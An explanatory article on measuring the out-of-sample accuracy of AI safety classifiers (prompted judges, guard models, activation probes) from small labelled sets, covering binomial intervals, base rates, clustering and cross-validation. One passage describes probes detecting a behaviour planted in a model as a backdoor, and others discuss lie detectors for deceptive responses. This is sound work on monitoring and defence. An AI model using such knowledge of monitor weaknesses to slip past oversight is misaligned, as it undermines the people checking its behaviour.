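# Estimating the out-of-sample accuracy of safety classifiers from small evaluation sets

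## What is a safety classifier, and what is out-of-sample accuracy?

A safety classifier is a learned model that sorts an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states into categories such as harmful and harmless, or deceptive and honest. Companies run these classifiers alongside chatbots and agents to decide which requests to block, which replies to withhold and which conversations a person should read. Before relying on a classifier, people need to estimate its out-of-sample accuracy, which is how often it will be right on new examples from the same source as the evaluation data. The estimate requires labelled examples, and for many kinds of harm only tens or hundreds exist, while the classifier may have thousands or billions of parameters. Much textbook advice on judging a model from little data assumes more examples than parameters.

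### Prompted judges, guard models and probes

The quickest classifier to set up is a prompted judge. An operator writes a policy, gives it to a language model together with the text to be classified, and takes the model's answer as the label. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard describes two downloadable models for this purpose. OpenAI trained them to reason from whatever policy the operator supplies, so the operator can start without labelled examples. One internal test applied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model matched the reference label under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% on this test, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

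A prompted judge has no fitted parameters, but people still fit it to labelled data by trying out wordings. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built detectors for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They wrote four templates for their prompted judges, scored each on labelled development data (about 1,900 examples in the published version), and kept one template for each language model.

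Fine-tuning goes further and changes the language model itself. A guard model is any language model prompted or fine-tuned to act as a safety classifier on text, and fine-tuned guard models need many more labels than prompted ones. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a Meta language model with seven billion parameters on three quarters of a collection of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and kept the rest for evaluation. Fine-tuning need not change every parameter. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, adjusted about 50,000 numbers at the input of a model with 62 billion parameters and left the model's own parameters unchanged.

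A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, whose input is a language model's activations rather than text. Activations are the internal numbers the model already computes while it processes a conversation, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini. Their training set held 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

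Some probes need far less data. In a post on what it calls defection probes, Anthropic built a detector from two texts. Both contained a question to the model about whether it was a helpful AI, answered yes in one and no in the other. The researchers subtracted the model's activations on one text from its activations on the other and used the difference as the detector. It separated prompts that would trigger a bad behaviour Anthropic had planted in the model from prompts that would not, with an AUC of 99.3%. AUC is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. Anthropic warns that planting the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect.

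### Why labels are scarce

Violations are rare in ordinary traffic. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, annotators must read about 150,000 conversations to find 150 harmful ones. Teams therefore get harmful examples from staff who attack the system on purpose (red-teamers) or from a language model prompted to write them. McKenzie and colleagues trained on roughly 8,000 synthetic samples partly for this reason. Data sets built this way contain a far larger share of harmful conversations than real traffic does, and the harm often differs in style.

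Labelling also takes expertise. Cybersecurity specialists labelled the short attack prompts for the Gemini probes, along with the "hard negatives", which are legitimate security questions that look like attacks. Meta used its in-house red team to label data for Llama Guard. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that having a trusted expert check every response in a modern training run is far too expensive, so they use a probe to decide which responses the expert should see. Careful readers also disagree. When McKenzie and colleagues had pairs of annotators judge whether the same conversations were high or low stakes, the two agreed about 78% of the time. "Accuracy" on such a task means agreement with a particular labeller, which in their case was mostly GPT-4o.

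According to Balashankar and colleagues, a new rule usually follows a news event, a new slur or a new attack pattern, and the team starts with perhaps five examples of violations, which it did not get to choose. Supervised fine-tuning traditionally takes thousands of examples per rule, and the lighter method they built on takes about a hundred.

A large data set can still contain few examples of a particular kind of harm. Of the 13,997 prompts in Llama Guard's data set, 89 concern suicide and self-harm. Holding out a random quarter of those for evaluation would give about 22 prompts, which is a small set for estimating how well the model handles self-harm prompts.

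### A probe with 4,097 parameters

Consider an invented case, with numbers that come from no real system. A team wants to detect harmful transcripts of an AI agent at work. The agent's language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 4,096 numbers at each layer, the same width that McKenzie and colleagues list for Llama-3.1-8B. The team picks one layer, averages the activations over all tokens of a transcript, and so turns every transcript into a single vector x of 4,096 numbers. It then fits a logistic regression:

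p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p(x) is the probability that the probe assigns to "harmful", and the probe flags a transcript if p(x) exceeds one half. The vector w holds one weight for each of the 4,096 inputs and b is a constant, so the probe has k = 4,097 parameters. The team has 300 labelled transcripts, half of them harmful. It fits the probe on 200 and keeps 100 for a single test. In that test, the probe flags 48 of the 50 harmful transcripts and 1 of the 50 harmless ones, so it classifies 97 of the 100 correctly.

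What the team would like to know is how the probe will do on the next transcript, and the one after that. Statisticians write this as an average over a source of data. Let P be the source from which the labelled pairs (x, y) come, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless, and let ℓ be a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each prediction. The true risk of a classifier f is its average penalty over everything the source could produce:

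R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has all of P. What the team can compute is the empirical risk, the average penalty over the n examples in hand:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, accuracy is one minus the risk. The probe's empirical risk on the test set is 0.03. Its out-of-sample accuracy is one minus its true risk, which is unknown.

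### Chance, optimism and change of source

Training accuracy is a poor guide to out-of-sample accuracy here. The probe has more than twenty adjustable parameters for every training transcript, and a linear model with more parameters than training examples can usually reproduce any set of labels, even one assigned by coin toss. A perfect score on the 200 training transcripts would therefore be no evidence that the probe had learned anything about harm.

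Test accuracy is better evidence, but it still describes P, and the probe will work on traffic from some other source Q. Accuracy on Q is out-of-distribution accuracy. The gap between the risk in use and the risk on the scored examples splits into two parts:

R_Q(f) − R̂(f) = [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)] + [R_P(f) − R̂(f)]

The bracket containing R_Q is the change of source, and more examples from P do not shrink it. The other bracket is the difference between the true risk on P and the empirical risk. If the team did not use the examples to fit the classifier or choose between versions of it, this difference averages zero over repeated samples and any one sample's difference is due to chance. Another 100 transcripts, for example, might have given 94 or 99 right answers instead of 97. If the team did use the examples in either way, the difference is positive on average. This average excess is called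 the optimism of the score, and it is added to the chance variation.

Selecting the best of many classifiers can inflate its score, even if none of them was fitted to the data. As a check on their defection probes, the Anthropic researchers tried 1,000 random directions in activation space. Most detected defection poorly, but the best reached an AUC of 95.3%. Some of that performance was probably real, since the planted behaviour left a very strong trace in the activations, but some may have been luck. Only testing the chosen direction on fresh examples can show how much was luck.

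Measuring accuracy on data from a new source requires a separate test. For example, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses 18 data sets to benchmark detectors of malicious prompts. It measures out-of-sample accuracy on held-out examples from the same data sets the detectors were trained on. To measure out-of-distribution accuracy, it trains on all the data sets but one and tests on the one left out.

The effect can be large. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their lie detector to catch 90% of deceptive responses from a Llama model. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses when it was trained on the data set they came from, and between 3.7% and 14% when it was trained on a different one.

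### Rates, AUC and log-loss

Accuracy combines two kinds of error with very different consequences, so most work on safety classifiers reports them separately. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, which is 48/50 or 96% for the probe. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, which is 1/50 or 2%. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

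Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a hard negative 2. These weights reflect a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and a different product might need different ones.

AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every harmful item scores higher than every harmless one. But AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached a mean AUC above 0.91 across six test sets, but at a false positive rate of 1% the best of them caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations. The best language-model classifier in the comparison caught 55%.

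Log-loss, also called cross-entropy, scores the probabilities themselves:

ℓ = −[y · ln p(x) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p(x))]

If a transcript is harmful and the probe gives it a 0.99 probability of being harmful, the log-loss is 0.01. At 0.6 it is 0.51, although the probe labels the transcript correctly in both cases. At 0.01 it is 4.6, so log-loss penalises confident mistakes severely. Training procedures minimise log-loss because, unlike accuracy, it is smooth in the parameters. Kramár and colleagues fitted their probes this way, and the team in the invented example does the same.

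### What a balanced test set leaves out

Half of the probe's test transcripts are harmful. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets in the same proportion, and it is a sensible way to spend scarce labels, because it gives both error rates a fair number of examples. It says nothing about how many flags will be correct in use. That share is the precision, and it depends on the base rate π, the proportion of harmful items in the traffic:

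precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is harmful and both of the probe's measured rates carry over exactly. Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are harmful, and the probe flags 96 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900, which makes 1,998 false alarms.

| | Test set (50 harmful, 50 harmless) | Traffic (100 harmful, 99,900 harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 48 | 96 |
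| Harmless items flagged | 1 | 1,998 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 98% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 98% | 4.6% |

The probe is no worse than before, and its accuracy has risen slightly, but a reviewer checking its flags will now find about 21 false alarms for every real case. Accuracy is nearly useless at this base rate because a classifier that never flags anything would score 99.9%.

Whether 4.6% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a false positive rate of 20 to 40% can be reasonable if a flag only sends the conversation to a more compute-intensive classifier, but that their probes could not be used alone where false alarms affect users directly. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, the probe's false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct. A test on 50 harmless transcripts cannot measure a rate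 that low, because a single false positive already gives a rate of 2%.

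## How precisely does a small test set measure accuracy?

The probe scored 97 out of 100. The more such scores vary from one test set to the next, the further this one could be from the probe's out-of-sample accuracy.

Let p be the probe's true error rate. If the test transcripts are independent draws from the source, each one is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability p. The number of errors X in n transcripts then follows a binomial distribution:

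P(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways of picking x transcripts out of n. The observed error rate p̂ = X/n equals p on average, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example, the team fixed the number of harmful transcripts at 50, which makes p̂ less variable than this formula implies, but the difference is too small to matter.

### The textbook interval

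For large n the binomial distribution looks like a normal (bell-shaped) curve, a consequence of the Central Limit Theorem. A normal curve has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Nobody knows p, so the textbook method puts p̂ in its place when calculating the standard deviation:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With 3 errors in 100, the standard deviation is 1.7 percentage points, and the Wald interval for the probe's accuracy runs from 93.7% to 100.3%. It is intended as a 95% confidence interval, meaning that intervals calculated this way should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The percentage that a method actually achieves is called its coverage.

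The interval's upper end can exceed 100%, but the bigger problem is that a test set with unusually few errors also gives a small estimate of the standard deviation, so the interval is narrowest when the accuracy estimate is highest. If there are no errors, the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, whether the test set has 5 items or 500. Suppose the probe's true accuracy is 97%. Any test set with zero or one error then gives an interval entirely above 97%, and about 19% of test sets have so few errors. Summing the binomial probabilities gives a coverage of 80% instead of 95%.

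Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the coverage of the Wald interval is erratic even in samples that look large enough. At n = 100, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% and 91.1% if it is 10.7%. If the true rate is 0.5%, coverage falls from 94.5% at n = 591 to 79.2% at n = 592. This happens because the interval from a sample with exactly one error just includes 0.5% at n = 591 and just misses it at n = 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one error. Textbooks often recommend checking that the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, but Brown and colleagues proved that coverage can still fall to 87.5% under this rule, however large the sample.

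### Intervals that work with few errors

Wilson's interval, from 1927, also relies on the normal curve, but it calculates the standard deviation separately for each candidate value of p. It keeps every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(n·p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

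Since z² is close to 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the error rate after adding two errors and two correct answers to the data. The interval therefore keeps some width even if there are no errors.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the normal curve and uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the error rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a probability of only 2.5%. A classifier with a true error rate of 8.5% makes three or fewer errors in 2.5% of samples of 100, so 8.5% is the upper end for the probe. The lower end is 0.6%, at which three or more errors would have a probability of 2.5%. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the two ends as quantiles of beta distributions, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Most statistical software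 can compute them:

lower end = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(X, n − X + 1)

upper end = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(X + 1, n − X)

A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same answer. It starts from a prior distribution for the true error rate p. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the distribution after seeing the data is Beta(X + 1, n − X + 1). The middle 95% of that distribution is a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, p has a 95% probability of lying inside it, an interpretation that does not apply to a particular confidence interval.

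Applied to the probe, the methods give these 95% intervals:

| | Accuracy (97 of 100) | True positive rate (48 of 50) | False positive rate (1 of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 93.7 to 100.3% | 90.6 to 101.4% | −1.9 to 5.9% |
| Wilson | 91.5 to 99.0% | 86.5 to 98.9% | 0.4 to 10.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 91.5 to 99.4% | 86.3 to 99.5% | 0.05 to 10.6% |
| Beta posterior | 91.6 to 98.9% | 86.5 to 98.8% | 0.5 to 10.4% |

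The false positive rate is the least certain of these in relative terms, and the probe's usefulness depends heavily on it. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful and the true positive rate is 96%, about 65% of flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.05%, but fewer than 1% would be correct at a rate of 10.6%. The earlier estimate from the measured rates, that 4.6% of flags would be correct, falls within this range.

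### Which interval to report

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then built intervals at confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how many contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test set with replacement, also contained it less often than intended. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

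This design favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals became too wide, although this problem shrank quickly as the test sets grew. Averaging over all accuracies from 0 to 1 also favours the normal approximation, which does much worse for classifiers that are nearly always right. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that, in a simulation with 20 items, the normal approximation's mean coverage was 85.1%, against 95.3% for Wilson's interval, and fell almost to zero for proportions near 0 or 1.

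Statisticians disagree about the best replacement. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, or a Bayesian one with a slightly different prior, for samples of 40 or fewer. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) prefers an adjusted version of Wilson's, especially for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes Wilson's interval as a compromise between the Wald interval, which is too narrow, and Clopper–Pearson, which is usually too wide. The advantage of Clopper–Pearson is that its coverage never falls below 95%, and Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. It is wider than the alternatives by about 1/n on average, which is one percentage point for 100 transcripts. That extra width seems acceptable where overstating a classifier's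 accuracy could do harm, and for the probe's accuracy the lower ends of the three better intervals are nearly identical.

Thulin also derives a formula for the sample size needed to give a Clopper–Pearson interval a chosen average width. If the probe's true accuracy is 97%, an average width of 4 points requires about 328 test transcripts, and 2 points requires about 1,216. The team's interval, from 100 transcripts, is 7.9 points wide.

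### How many harmless items prove a low false positive rate?

Suppose a classifier flags none of n harmless items. If its true false positive rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the rule for samples of more than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it when reading about operations with no recorded complications.

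With 50 harmless transcripts and no false alarms, the team could rule out only rates above 5.8%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, at which about half of the probe's flags would be correct, it would need about 3,000 harmless transcripts without one false alarm. A single false alarm would raise the requirement to about 4,700. (These are one-sided limits, which put the whole 5% risk of error on the upper end. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval puts 2.5% there, and its upper end after a clean result is about 3.7/n.)

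A good probe could easily fail such a test. If its actual false positive rate were 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, it would have only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 harmless transcripts. A team that wants a good chance of passing therefore needs either a probe with a false positive rate well below the limit or a larger test set.

The same arithmetic applies to missed harmful prompts. A held-out quarter of Llama Guard's data contains about 22 self-harm prompts. A guard model that caught all of them might still miss up to 13% of such prompts in the long run.

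### Paraphrases of the same prompt

Binomial intervals assume independent items, but safety test sets often break this assumption. Red-teamers try variations on an attack that worked, and a language model asked for harmful examples may produce many paraphrases of each seed prompt. A classifier that catches one paraphrase will probably catch the others, so each new paraphrase adds less information than a new attack would.

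Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with this by using clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. (A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an average.) Let s be 1 for a correctly classified item and 0 for an error, let s̄ be the average score, and let SE be the standard error calculated as if all items were independent. The corrected version is

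SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items from the same cluster. If the classifier tends to get whole clusters right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller compared the two versions on real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into many languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

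If every cluster has m items, and the scores within a cluster have correlation ρ, the formula becomes simpler. The sum then has n(m − 1) terms, each of which averages ρ times the variance of a single score. The variance of the measured accuracy is therefore larger than it would be for independent items by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose the probe's 50 harmful test transcripts are five paraphrases each of ten seed prompts, and results for paraphrases of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is then 3, and the effective sample size is about 17. Catching 16 of 17 gives a Clopper–Pearson interval from 71% to 99.9%, compared with 86.3% to 99.5% for 48 of 50. If the correlation were 1, the effective sample size would be 10.

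The team would have to estimate ρ from its own data, and ten seeds with two missed transcripts are too little data to estimate it well. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered evaluations and found that intervals based on clustered standard errors still had the wrong coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that let accuracy vary by cluster had the right coverage at every sample size. A cautious alternative is to test one transcript per seed and accept the smaller n.

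### Comparing two classifiers

When a new classifier and an old one are tested on the same items, Miller recommends comparing them by subtracting their scores item by item and calculating the standard error of the differences. Items that are hard for one classifier are usually hard for the other too, and the subtraction removes this shared variation.

Suppose a second probe gets 93 of the same 100 transcripts right, 4 points below the first. If we treat the two results as independent, the normal-approximation interval for the difference runs from −2 to 10 points. But if the second probe missed the same three transcripts as the first and four more, the paired interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points. This interval excludes zero and appears to show that the first probe is better.

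The normal approximation is also misleading here because the probes disagree on only four transcripts, which are the only evidence of a difference in accuracy. If the probes were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same probe with probability 1/8, so even a unanimous split is weak evidence that one probe is more accurate. In the paired simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short of its intended coverage in small samples.

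Miller also gives a formula for the number of items that a comparison needs. For a 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V/δ²

where V is the variance of the paired differences. If two probes disagree on 5% of transcripts and one is truly 3 points more accurate, V is about 0.049 and the team needs about 430 transcripts. Miller's own example, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between models, arrives at 969 questions for a 3-point difference and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The example takes V as 1/9, but its assumptions give 1/12, which would lower the number to about 727. Either way, 100 test transcripts are too few to rank two good probes that differ by only a few points.

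### AUC and thresholds

AUC compares every harmful transcript with every harmless one, which makes 2,500 comparisons in the example. These comparisons are far from independent, because each transcript appears in 50 of them. A single harmless transcript that scores above all the harmful ones lowers the AUC by 0.02.

Counting the pairs that have a transcript in common gives the variance of a measured AUC. Let A be its true value, n₁ the number of harmful items and n₀ the number of harmless ones. If no two scores are tied,

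variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₀ − A²)] / (n₁ · n₀)

Here Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful items both score above the same harmless item, and Q₀ is the probability that one random harmful item scores above two random harmless ones. Both depend on how the scores are distributed. For exponential distributions, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₀ = 2A²/(1 + A). Under these formulas, with a true AUC of 0.98 and 50 items of each kind, the standard deviation of the estimated AUC is 0.014, about five times what 2,500 independent comparisons would give. A normal interval around 0.98 would extend past 1, so AUC has the same problem near its maximum as accuracy does.

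Setting the threshold from data adds further uncertainty. Suppose the team sets it at the highest score among 50 harmless validation transcripts, so that the probe flags none of them. A new harmless transcript is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1/51 chance of scoring above the threshold. The true false positive rate is therefore about 2% on average, and for one in twenty such sets it exceeds 5.8%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the team would need 299 harmless transcripts all scoring at or below the threshold, and for 0.1% it would again need about 3,000.

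This also limits results such as "43% of harmful conversations caught at a false positive rate of 1%". Such a figure depends on the highest-scoring 1% of the harmless transcripts, which amounts to half a transcript if there are only 50 of them.

### Wrong labels in the test set

All these intervals assume the labels are correct. If a share η of them is wrong, a classifier's agreement with the labels can differ from its true accuracy by up to η in either direction, because only the mislabelled items can be scored incorrectly. With 5% of labels wrong, 97% agreement is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 92% to 98%, before accounting for sampling error. A larger test set doesn't narrow this range.

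The direction of the error depends on whether the classifier and the labeller make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent and the classifier's true accuracy is a,

expected agreement = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random (η = 5%), a perfect classifier would score 95% and one with a true accuracy of 97% would score 92.3%, so random labelling errors make a good classifier look worse than it is. Labelling errors can also raise the score if the same language model labelled both the training and the test transcripts, because a probe can learn that model's habitual mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them.

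Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of η. If each conversation has one right answer and both annotators err independently at the same rate, the 78% agreement in the study by McKenzie and colleagues implies an error rate of about 13%. Some of the conversations were probably ambiguous, and even careful annotators could not have given those a correct label.

Labelling errors matter even more when the measured rate is tiny. If 3 of 3,000 transcripts labelled harmless are actually harmful and the probe rightly flags them, those three alone give it an apparent false positive rate of 0.1%. Rereading every flagged transcript fixes most of this problem. Rereading only the transcripts where the probe and the label disagree is less suitable for correcting accuracy, because it misses those where both are wrong and so can raise the measured accuracy but never lower it.

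### Why the number of parameters drops out

The probe has 4,097 parameters, but that number appears in none of the intervals above. They depend only on the number of test items and the number of errors. The same holds for a simpler and looser limit, Hoeffding's bound. For a classifier fixed before the test, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here R̂(f) is the error rate on the test set and R(f) is the true error rate. With 3 errors in 100 and δ = 5%, the bound puts the true error rate at no more than 15.2%. The exact binomial calculation gives a lower upper limit, 7.6%, because it accounts for the smaller variation in error counts when errors are rare.

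*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) states both limits for every possible classifier and data source. The proof treats the classifier as a fixed rule that is wrong on a random item with some probability R(f). The number of errors on n independent items is then binomial with that probability, regardless of the classifier's internal structure. A large model trained on 200 transcripts may well learn a bad rule, but a bad rule makes more errors on the test set, where the team can count them.

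A guard model with seven billion parameters, or a person labelling by hand, would therefore get the same Clopper–Pearson interval as the probe, 91.5% to 99.4%, after classifying 97 of the same 100 transcripts correctly. Model size is relevant to the gap between training accuracy and out-of-sample accuracy, and bounds computed from training data usually include it or some other measure of complexity.

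The interval applies only to the probe that the team tested. If the team retrains on another 200 transcripts, it gets a different probe, whose accuracy could be higher or lower.

Langford lists the independence of the examples as the only assumption that nobody can verify. Whoever trains the classifier must also commit to it without knowledge of the test examples. The team would break this condition by trying the probe on several layers and keeping the one that scored best on the 100 test transcripts. A guard model's developer can break it unintentionally if the test items were already on the internet when the developer collected the training data.

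## Can the same few examples serve to train, choose and test a classifier?

The team trained its probe on 200 transcripts and tested it on the other 100. More training data would probably have improved the probe, and more test data would have given a more precise estimate of its accuracy, but each transcript could be used for only one or the other. Cross-validation and the bootstrap use every transcript for both, by fitting the classifier many times on different parts of the data and scoring each fit only on transcripts left out of its training.

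### Cross-validation and the bootstrap, step by step

In K-fold cross-validation, the team divides its n = 300 transcripts into K groups, or folds. With K = 10, the steps are:

1. Shuffle the transcripts and divide them into ten folds of 30.
2. Set one fold aside and fit a probe on the other 270 transcripts.
3. Classify the 30 transcripts in that fold and give each an error score eᵢ, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.
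4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other nine folds, fitting a new probe each time.
5. Average all 300 error scores: CV = (1/n) · Σ eᵢ.

The team would then normally fit a final probe on all 300 transcripts and discard the other ten. Since those ten learned from 270 transcripts instead of 300, the estimate is slightly pessimistic, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) point out in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. Leave-one-out cross-validation almost removes this pessimism by making every transcript its own fold. It needs 300 fits on 299 transcripts each, although for some least-squares classifiers a formula gives all the leave-one-out errors from a single fit. Under certain conditions, leave-one-out is equivalent in large samples to AIC, a criterion that needs only one fit. Fine-tuning a guard model 300 times would take a lot of compute, so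 five or ten folds are more practical there.

Paraphrases of the same prompt must go into the same fold. Otherwise the probe could train on four versions of an attack and be tested on the fifth, which would overstate its accuracy on new attacks.

The bootstrap replaces the folds with random draws:

1. Draw 300 transcripts at random from the 300, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
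2. Fit a probe on this resample.
3. Score it on the transcripts missing from the resample.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and average the error rates.

A given transcript is missing from a resample with probability (1 − 1/300)³⁰⁰, or about 37%. Each probe therefore learns from only about 190 different transcripts, which makes the estimate more pessimistic than that of ten-fold cross-validation. A common correction, the .632 estimator, mixes in the error on the training data:

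error = 0.368 · (training error) + 0.632 · (error on missing transcripts)

This correction fails for a classifier that fits every training label exactly. If the labels came from coin tosses, the training error would be 0 and the error on missing transcripts 50%, so the formula would estimate an error of 31.6% for a classifier that does no better than chance. The team's probe has enough parameters to run into this problem. Efron and Tibshirani proposed a modified version, .632+, in 1997 for such overfitting.

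Unlike this procedure, the bootstrap that Bowyer and colleagues tested doesn't refit the model, so its intervals measure only the uncertainty from sampling the test set.

### What cross-validation estimates

Ten-fold cross-validation scores ten probes, and the team will deploy none of them. It will deploy the probe fitted on all 300 transcripts, and no transcripts remain to test that one. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish two quantities that the estimate might describe:

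Err(T) = the expected error, on new examples, of the classifier fitted to the training set T

Err = the average of Err(T) over all training sets of the same size from the same source

A team about to deploy a classifier wants Err(T), the error of the classifier it trained on its particular training set T. Bates and colleagues argue that cross-validation instead estimates Err, the average error over possible training sets. They proved this for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, with normally distributed noise of constant variance. For a given set of inputs, the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals (the labels minus the fitted values), while the fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients. The residuals and coefficients are independent in this setting, so an unlucky fit does not make the cross-validation score any worse.

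Suppose someone gave the same inputs a second set of labels with fresh noise. The result implies that cross-validating on the new labels would estimate the accuracy of the model trained on the original labels exactly as well as cross-validating on the original labels does.

The theorem does not cover the team's probe, which is a logistic regression with more parameters than there are transcripts. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the estimate and Err(T). Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also produced a weak link between them. The team should therefore read a cross-validated accuracy of 96% as the typical accuracy of probes built this way from about 300 transcripts. Its own probe could be better or worse than that without the score showing it.

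By contrast, the test on 100 transcripts describes one particular probe, provided the team deploys it without refitting.

### Why the error bars come out too short

The 300 error scores from cross-validation are not independent, because the ten probes share most of their training data and every transcript helps to train the probes that classify the others. The usual error bar treats the scores as independent, as it would for a single test set.

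Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the variance. With m transcripts in each fold,

variance of CV = (1/n) · σ² + ((m − 1)/n) · ω + ((n − m)/n) · γ

Here σ² is the variance of a single error score, ω is the covariance of two scores from the same fold and γ is the covariance of two scores from different folds. For 300 transcripts in ten folds, the formula multiplies σ² by 1/300 but γ by 0.9. A correlation of 0.4% between scores in different folds would therefore double the variance, and the usual error bar would not reflect any of the increase.

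It would help if the team could estimate ω and γ from the scores, but Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula applied to the 300 scores gives the right variance on average for every possible data source. They first showed that any such formula would have to be a weighted sum of products of two scores. Let μ be the mean error. The expected product is σ² + μ² for a score with itself, ω + μ² for two scores in the same fold and γ + μ² for two scores in different folds. If a, b and c are the total weights on these three kinds of product, the formula's expected value is

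a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²)

Matching the true variance requires a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n and c = (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But the μ² terms cancel only if a, b and c add up to 0, so no choice of weights meets both conditions.

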